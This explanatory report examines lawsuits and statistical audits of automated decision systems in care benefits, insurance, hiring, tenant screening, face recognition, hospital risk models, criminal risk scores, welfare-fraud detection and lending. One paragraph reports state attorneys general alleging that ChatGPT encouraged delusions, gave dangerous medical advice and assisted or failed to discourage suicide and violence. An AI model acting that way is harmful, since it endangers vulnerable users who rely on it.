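Arkansas's ARChoices program pays for help with tasks such as dressing and bathing so that people with disabilities can receive care in their communities. It served about 8,800 people in 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In 2016 the state's human services department replaced their decisions with a formula known as Resource Utilization Groups. An assessor still questioned each person, but software used the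 answers to sort people into groups, which determined their hours.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018. Seven recipients sued in January 2017 over what their lawyers called a secret algorithm in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight Against Secretive Medicaid* (2017). They alleged that it had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to the summary in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). That average does not describe the program as a whole, since people whose hours went up had no reason to sue.

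Litigation over the formula also exposed mistakes in the software. Lecher reported that the vendor had installed a version that failed to account for diabetes. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people wrong results, mostly by lowering their hours. A recipient could hardly have found either mistake on her own, because she saw only her own total.

In the state case, Judge Wendell Griffen ordered the department on May 14, 2018, to stop using the formula because it had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it, the Associated Press (2018) reported. Within days, the department proposed an emergency rule that would have let it continue without notice. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt of court, and the department filed an appeal in June, the Associated Press reported. His ruling concerned how the department adopted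 the formula, not the coding errors, so the department could in principle have brought back the same formula after a proper period for public comment. It is impossible to know whether comments would have uncovered the errors, but publication would have given outsiders a chance to look for them.

In *Court Ordered Information*, the Arkansas Department of Human Services explained that federal officials had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. During the dispute, a federal official confirmed that Arkansas could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion, which she called a subjective method, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. A department spokeswoman said the department would not make thousands of people wait for services when a faster legal route existed. Critics quoted in the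 Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018) replied that the department had created its own emergency. It could have put the rule out for comment at any time in the 16 months since the suit began.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known American lawsuit over automated decisions in health care concerns nH Predict, a tool owned by UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide public Medicare benefits to older and disabled Americans. After a hospital stay, a patient may need weeks of therapy in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to keep paying. nH Predict estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in the facility by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients.

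In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth stops paying when the software predicts that a patient should be ready to leave, whatever the treating doctor thinks. They say managers told employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and disciplined or fired those who did not. The 1% figure comes from an investigation by the health news outlet STAT.

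Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall. UnitedHealth stopped covering his nursing care in July 2022, a few weeks after a doctor ordered intensive physical therapy. The family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later, according to Payerchin (2023) in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*.

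UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Its fullest account is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients' progress and can approve care but cannot deny it. If a coordinator is unsure whether Medicare's criteria cover further care, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case individually without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge, for example by arranging safety equipment at home.

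The company says coordinators also use the tool to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies for coverage, so the prediction can affect how soon the insurer has an opportunity to stop paying. The company also says that since May 2023 coordinators have not used the tool when deciding whether to authorize a stay in advance, which suggests that they did before then. Both points indicate that the tool has been used for more than informing families, though neither shows that it replaced doctors' judgment.

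The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", a figure many news reports have repeated. They mean that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients appeal, which they allege "upon information and belief" (a lawyer's phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove). They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that number comes from a study of a different market, the plans sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act.

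Even if both figures were correct, they would be almost no help in estimating how often the insurer is wrong. Suppose it denies 10,000 stays. If 0.2% of the patients appeal, that is 20 people, of whom 18 win. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,980 denials, so the true number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998. The figures also leave out decisions to approve care. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all denials. But some patients with strong cases may be too sick to pursue an appeal.

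A reversal is also an imperfect sign of error. A patient may win because the doctor sent better records the second time. Lokken's family lost several appeals, so the insurer was right about him by the plaintiffs' measure, which treats reversals as errors. Independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all decisions, including approvals, to find the real error rate. To test the tool itself, they would have to compare its predicted stays with the care patients turned out to need.

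Denial rates provide some further evidence. In *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients' lawyers cite a Senate staff report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. This large rise followed the introduction of nH Predict, but UnitedHealth also handed the management of this care to naviHealth, the tool's developer, in July 2019. New staff and review procedures arrived with the software, so the denial rates don't show how much of the rise was due to the software itself. naviHealth also manages stays in rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where it does not use nH Predict, according to the evidence before the court.

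In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, both based on the insurance contract, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. If the plaintiffs show that software made the decisions instead, they could win without proving that the software was inaccurate. The court may therefore never have to decide whether any of these patients should have received more care.

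The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the nH Predict tool's goals, its expected benefits and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors. UnitedHealth must also produce projected savings from buying naviHealth, performance evaluations of care coordinators, and its internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict. But the magistrate judge refused access to the tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines because she did not consider them relevant to a breach of contract.

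By September 2026 the court had not certified a class. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied nearly every allegation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. Three patients, Carol Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull, were suing in their own names in April 2024 but have since died, and their estates have replaced them as plaintiffs.

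### Workday and the liability of vendors

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, although he had never applied to work there.

Federal discrimination law covers employers and their agents. Mobley argues that Workday acted as an agent because companies gave it a task that employers have traditionally done themselves, deciding which applicants to reject. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that this could make Workday liable if the facts are as he alleges. She distinguished software that recommends some candidates and rejects others from spreadsheets and email programs, which only carry out the employer's decisions. She did not accept his alternative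 argument that Workday was an employment agency.

The theory matters because many employers can use the same product. If 100 employers use a biased screening tool, each sees only its own applicants and may have too few to notice a pattern. The vendor is much better placed to find and fix the problem. A rule that covered only employers would give the vendor less reason to test its tool.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claims to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, a form of group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It is open to applicants aged 40 and over who were denied a recommendation by Workday's tools since September 2020. Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. The group could therefore be very large, but one person may have sent hundreds of applications, and the figure doesn't measure how many rejections,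 if any, were discriminatory. The legal test at this stage is lenient, and Workday can later ask the judge to break up the group.

On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin mostly rejected Workday's request to dismiss additions to the case (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs in other states because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens people out based on signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment, to proceed. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure for adding it.

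Workday calls the claims false. It says that its tools do not make hiring decisions, that they use only qualifications and not protected traits, and that it tests them rigorously for harm to protected groups. Using only qualifications does not answer the claim about employment gaps, because a gap can seem like a qualification and also be a proxy for illness. The testing could be a much stronger answer, depending on what it measured and found. So far the plaintiffs have not proved that the software discriminates, and most of the rulings have concerned who can be sued and by whom.

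### Tenant scores and false face matches

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score meant to predict whether an applicant will be a reliable tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of the rent directly to the landlord. She was turned down for an apartment after her score fell below the required minimum. In a suit filed in 2022, she and another applicant alleged that the score counted credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored the voucher, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. If the allegation is right, the score relied on a poor proxy for reliability, because past credit trouble is a weaker sign that a tenant will miss rent when the government pays much of it.

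In 2023, a judge allowed housing discrimination claims against SafeRent to proceed, despite the company's argument that landlords decided whom to accept. SafeRent then settled for about $2.3 million, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. The company admitted no wrongdoing and maintained that its scores complied with the law, but said that continuing to defend them would take too much time and money. For five years, it may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an outside body acceptable to the plaintiffs has validated the score. The plaintiffs thus used a lawsuit over past scoring to obtain a check that applies before future applicants are scored.

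In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of past shoplifting or other misconduct. The commission alleged that the company filled its database with tens of thousands of images, many of them blurry, and never properly tested how accurate the matches were. When the system reported a match, employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

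Some of the errors should have been obvious. The commission said that a single image produced more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles, more stores than one person could have visited in that time. It also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. The company said that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, which concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, and that it had ended the pilot before the investigation began. The case did not go to trial. But even a limited pilot exposes customers to the errors if employees act on the matches. A shadow run, in which staff checked the alerts but confronted nobody, would have revealed the false matches safely.

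State officials have also recently begun to sue chatbot makers. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The allegations concern conversations, not decisions about who gets a job or a benefit.

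### Access to evidence, and people who never find out

Litigation can force a company or agency to open its files. Outsiders could not otherwise learn what savings UnitedHealth expected from naviHealth, or that a vendor in Arkansas had installed the wrong version of a formula. But the documents that a court considers relevant depend on the legal claim, so the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case may learn much about what managers wanted from nH Predict without ever being able to measure its accuracy.

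Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they obtained none. Stewart does not claim that access to evidence caused the successes. Lawyers tend to take on cases that already look strong, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still going on. One researcher classified all the cases and, when in doubt, counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about how the system behaved. This exaggerates the link, because challengers who can make such a claim already have a better case.

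The study counts a settlement of $50,000 or more as a success, and a settlement usually leaves the facts unresolved, so a high success rate does not mean that courts often find systems unlawful. SafeRent's $2.3 million settlement reflects what both sides thought a trial might cost them, so it cannot be used to calculate how many people were wrongly denied a home.

The larger gap in the record is the people who never sue because they do not know software was involved. Experts quoted by Claims Journal gave this as one reason why there has been so little litigation over hiring tools, which surveys suggest more than 80% of American employers use. A rejected applicant gets a short email that rarely gives the reason, and she cannot see how other applicants fared. The commission alleged that Rite Aid did not tell customers it was scanning their faces and that it discouraged employees from revealing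 it. Even people who know about a tool may not get its output. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case say patients who asked for their reports were told the information was proprietary, a claim UnitedHealth denies.

People may discover a hidden rule in automated software only by luck. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a case in which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing. According to the commission, the case began when a rejected applicant submitted an otherwise identical application with a later date of birth and was offered an interview.

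Stewart proposes to make such tests a right. A person refused a job or a loan could ask for the system to be rerun with one detail changed and see whether the outcome changed, without seeing the code. Such a test would have exposed iTutorGroup's alleged rule in minutes. It would work less well on a complex score in which many details interact, and it would help only people who had been told that a system was used in the decision.

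## Statistical studies of systems in use

Lawsuits seldom establish how often an automated system is wrong. To measure that, researchers need the scores it gave to a large number of people and a record of what happened to them afterward, such as who fell ill, who was arrested again or whose claim contained a mistake. Organizations that use these systems rarely release both. Researchers who have obtained both have measured the errors, seen which groups they affected and sometimes found the cause. They usually can't tell whether people would have fared better without the system, because that requires a comparison with decisions made some other way.

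### Medical spending as a proxy for illness

Many American hospitals run "care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The study used the product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

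At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, about 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same scores.

The software did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, assuming that people who need the most care cost the most. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so coverage can't explain the gap. The researchers pointed to obstacles such as transportation and childcare, lower trust in the health system,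 and the way doctors treat Black patients. A developer that ran only the industry's usual test, which compared scores with costs, would have found almost no bias.

To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients put forward who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which would not be available in advance, so a real model would probably produce a smaller increase.

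The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when a model predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The top group in the chronic-conditions model accounted for less of the total cost than the top group in the cost model (12.1% compared with 16.5%), but more of the active chronic conditions (14.8% compared with 10.5%). Which model is better depends on whether the program exists to save money or to reach the sickest people.

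Doctors could correct the scores but made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Doctors did not fully control enrollment, which also depended on administrative rules.

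The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the study was published, they were working on a version for future release. Both the original test and the correction used existing records, so the developer could have done the same work before any hospital bought the software.

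The study measured which patients were sick and which ones the software selected for extra care. Like the hospitals, Obermeyer and colleagues assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would gain most from that care. They did not compare the software with doctors choosing patients on their own, and those doctors might have overlooked many of the same people.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save a patient's life. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, and many relied on Epic's own figures for how accurate it was.

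Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on patients at Michigan Medicine and published the results in 2021. The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The Michigan team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

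The study covered 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. According to a press summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Over ten months, the model would have raised false alarms in roughly 6,000 hospitalizations and caught 843 cases. Doctors may have recognized many of the missed cases, so the 67% doesn't measure how many patients went untreated.

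Much of the gap between the two accuracy figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. But an alert is of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment, so the Michigan test came closer to measuring what hospitals needed to know.

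Results also varied between hospitals. Outside tests of the first model have produced AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The old model kept running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, most of the new model's alerts were still false, but between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged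 had sepsis, roughly twice the old model's share.

Catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that used a threshold from elsewhere could therefore miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Epic also advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases fell within that hour and had no blood count available, and the test excluded them.

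The researchers did not examine whether the new alerts saved lives. All four health systems had tuned the model first, so the results are little evidence of how it performs without tuning. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organizations still used the first version, four years after the Michigan results.

### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

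The dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score mentioned earlier, was about what counted as bias. ProPublica objected that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants far more often than White ones. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, ProPublica also found that White defendants who reoffended were almost twice as likely as Black defendants who reoffended to have been labelled low-risk.

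Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, rejected both the finding and the measure behind it. It defended the tool by arguing that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for Black and White defendants.

Both sides could be right because they started from different groups of people. ProPublica took the defendants who stayed out of trouble and counted how many the tool had flagged. Northpointe took the defendants whom the tool had flagged and counted how many stayed out of trouble. The two counts are linked by an identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017:

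FPR = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

- *b* is the base rate, here the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

This is the formula from the earlier fraud example, rearranged, and it follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *bN*(1 − FNR). Multiplying that by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the number it flags wrongly, and dividing that number by the (1 − *b*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the FPR.

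Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it fails to flag 35% of those who reoffend. But half of one group reoffends, compared with only 30% of the other.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 195 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 130 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
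| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. No adjustment to the software can make all three measures equal unless both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

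A court could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate. It would then miss more reoffenders in that group and treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. ProPublica's measure seems more important if a flag leads to jail, since a person who would not have reoffended loses their liberty. But a judge interpreting a score needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant.

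The base rates are also questionable, because studies of reoffending usually count new arrests or charges, which depend partly on whom the police watch. Some people counted as correctly flagged may have done only what others did without being caught. The identity still holds for the recorded figures, but it can't correct errors in them.

### Welfare-fraud scores in Sweden, Rotterdam and France

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to decide whom to investigate among parents claiming a benefit for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet spent three years asking the agency about it. The agency refused almost every request, including one for figures it had already published in its annual reports. The reporters eventually got data from a supervisory body that had examined the model in 2018. The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated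 in 2017, 5,082 of them selected by the model and 1,047 picked at random.

The random cases showed how common mistakes were in each group, regardless of whom the model flagged. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to flag them. Among parents whose claims contained no mistakes, it was 1.7 times as likely to flag a woman as a man. A difference in base rates therefore can't explain this gap, though it might explain the one in COMPAS.

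The model wrongly flagged people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as people with a Swedish background. The ratio was more than three for people without a university degree and for people with below-median incomes. Each of these groups also made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the people in the random sample who made mistakes. But the model's flags were 1.2 times as likely to be right for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish background, so the model would appear to treat people with a Swedish background worse if it were judged only by how reliable its flags are.

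These ratios describe a small risk for any one applicant, since the model selected roughly one in 190 of the approximately 978,000 applications the agency received. The data also recorded mistakes rather than fraud. For its public estimates of fraud, the agency checked a random sample of applications and counted any with two or more wrongly paid days as deliberate cheating, without investigating intent. That rule classed nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraudulent, while a cut-off of four days would have classed just over 6% that way.

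The agency later designed its own fairness test. A group failed the first step only if its share of the people selected was at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differed by more than 30 percentage points. These limits would have let the model select nearly four times as many women as men. When the reporters ran the 2017 data through the full procedure, the model passed. A fairness test this loose offers little protection, even if an agency follows it faithfully.

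The agency did not dispute the reporters' analysis. It replied that being selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But Lighthouse Reports describes the investigations as invasive and says they can leave people without benefits they are entitled to, which weakens the agency's reply. The agency has said that eligible applicants receive their money whether or not the model flags them.

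Amnesty International (2024), which had reviewed the reporters' methods, called for the agency to stop using the system immediately. Sweden's data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025. The agency stopped using the model during the inspection, and the authority closed the case that November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* quotes the agency as saying that it suspended the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now report parents' absences directly. Unlike a risk score, those reports let the agency check a claim against what a parent actually did.

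Rotterdam was much more open. Lighthouse Reports (2023) had sent more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries before the Dutch city agreed to hand over the model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but accidentally included it in the code of a web page of charts. The data contained no names or phone numbers.

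From 2017 to 2021 the city scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills, relationship history and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. To isolate the effect of sex, the reporters made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both. Being a woman made a person 1.25 times as likely to be flagged. They tested poor Dutch the same way, changing several inputs, and found that it made a person 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. Parenthood and money troubles also raised scores. The profile of a migrant mother, which combined many of these traits, was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a profile with the opposite traits.

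Being young raised a person's score more than any other trait. The model learned this pattern from training data that included only 52 people under 27, while a sample that matched the city's welfare population would have included about 880.

The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. Random checks found rule violations, including honest mistakes, in about 21% of cases. If the evaluation used the same measure, about 32% of the people the model flagged would have broken a rule, and the other two thirds or so would have broken none.

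The reporters did not have the results of investigations for each group, so they could not calculate false positive rates as they later did in Sweden. They also could not tell from the scores alone whether young people or parents broke the rules more often. Even with the results, they might not have been able to tell, because the city had chosen some of the people in its training data through anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at particular groups.

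Rotterdam accepted the general findings and said its own tests had shown similar bias. It had changed the inputs four times without solving the problem, and it concluded that language skills were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. The model's code included a test for whether it flagged particular groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the test. According to an account on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, the city suspended the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes say in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city discontinued the model in 2023. They argue that a close look at its categories could have revealed the biases before anyone used it.

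France's family benefits agency, CNAF, uses an algorithm that scores half of the country's population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Suspicion Machines*. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of two older versions through records requests and published its analysis in 2023. A person's score rose if they had a low income, were unemployed, lived in a poor neighborhood, or worked while receiving a disability allowance. The agency withheld the code of the version then in use, arguing that disclosure would help people evade checks, and defended the scoring as a way to find incorrect payments. In October 2024, 15 organizations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the country's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. The old code does not show how often the algorithm wrongly cast suspicion on people. Measuring that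 would require the results of the agency's checks.

### A public employment agency in Barcelona

Most of these studies examined a single score. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed jobseekers through a longer process. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, uses a commercial search platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. An analyst at the agency turns the employer's requirements into search terms, reviews the profiles the platform returns and draws up a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022.

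Overall, men and women appeared to do equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions, so the hiring figure is less reliable than the figures for earlier stages.

The audit found gaps between women and men when it divided the shortlists by type of job. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 a year, 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men reached the shortlist. The ratio was 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. For full-time jobs it was 0.76. There was no significant gap in the lowest-paid jobs, and in part-time jobs women did slightly better than men. Of candidates from Spain, 10.3% reached a shortlist, compared with about 6% of those from elsewhere, but the audit could not take language skills or foreign qualifications into account.

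The causes of these gaps are hard to determine. The data did not include candidates' skills or work experience, and a quarter of the records were missing the person's sex. Candidates with degrees were about 40% less likely to be shortlisted than high-school graduates, perhaps because many of the jobs were entry-level. Women in the pool were more likely to have degrees, so some of their disadvantage may come from a preference against overqualified applicants. The same person could also appear in many pairings, so tests that treat each pairing as independent overstate the certainty of the results.

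The audit found no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the local labor force. They may never have registered, the platform or the analysts may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Their absence is a more basic problem than a low shortlisting rate, and comparing the success of the people in the data would not reveal it.

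The gender gap in shortlisting also shrank, from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so something else must have changed too. Galdón-Clavell concludes that deployers should monitor such systems continuously, since a single audit may soon be out of date. Her firm, Eticas, sells audits and so stands to gain from that advice, but the changes in the data support it.

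The vendor told neither the auditors nor Barcelona Activa how TalentClue matched and ranked candidates. The agency kept no record of its analysts' search terms or their reasons for rejecting people. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody logged when they did, so the audit could not determine whether those filters had caused any of the gaps.

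## Evidence from loan data

Economists who study lending usually have data on the loans but not on the software that approved or priced them. Most US mortgage lenders must report each application to the government, including the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex and the lender's decision. For credit cards, car loans and student loans, lenders generally may not ask about race, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds errors.

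Studies of loan data usually compare applicants who have similar recorded finances. For example, a researcher might check whether lenders refused Black applicants more often than other applicants with the same income, loan size and credit score. If a gap remains, the lenders may have discriminated, or they may have relied on something missing from the data, such as savings or an unstable job.

Controlling for more variables can also hide discrimination. Suppose a lender marks down graduates of certain colleges, and Black applicants attended those colleges more often than other applicants did. A researcher who compares only graduates of the same college will find no racial gap, because the lender treats those graduates alike. Someone has to decide which of a lender's reasons are legitimate before anyone can conclude much from the statistics.

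Repayment records also don't settle whether lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard. A higher standard might make Black borrowers default less often than White ones, but default rates also depend on how risk varies among the applicants who meet the standard. If a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 8%, and the approved borrowers have an average risk of 2% in one group and 6% in the other, the second group will default three times as often even though the lender applied the same standard to both.

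*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025), by Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo, shows how much the missing variables can matter. The researchers used confidential mortgage records that included credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. Most lenders rely on these systems, which do not use race. Observable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. At least some of that remainder was due to risks that the researchers could not see directly but that the automated recommendations reflected.

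Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, makes a claim that often appears in policy disputes, that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of color more often regardless of credit score, income, loan size and other factors. The gap that remains after accounting for those factors may well be real, but it does not by itself measure discrimination.

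### Interest rates when someone else bears the risk

Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace found a way around part of this problem in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* (2022). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee many American mortgages against default. They charge the lender a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value. Once a lender has paid the fee and sold the loan, it bears almost none of the default risk. If two borrowers fall in the same cell of the fee table, the lender pays about the same to insure their loans, so any difference in their interest rates must come from something other than default risk.

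"Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era," a 2019 working paper, estimated that Black and Latino borrowers paid interest rates 0.079 percentage points higher than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home, and 0.036 points higher on refinancing. On a $250,000 loan, the larger gap comes to just under $200 a year. A single borrower would probably not notice that, but the paper put the total extra interest at $765 million a year. It also found that the gap was about 40% smaller at online lenders that relied on algorithms.

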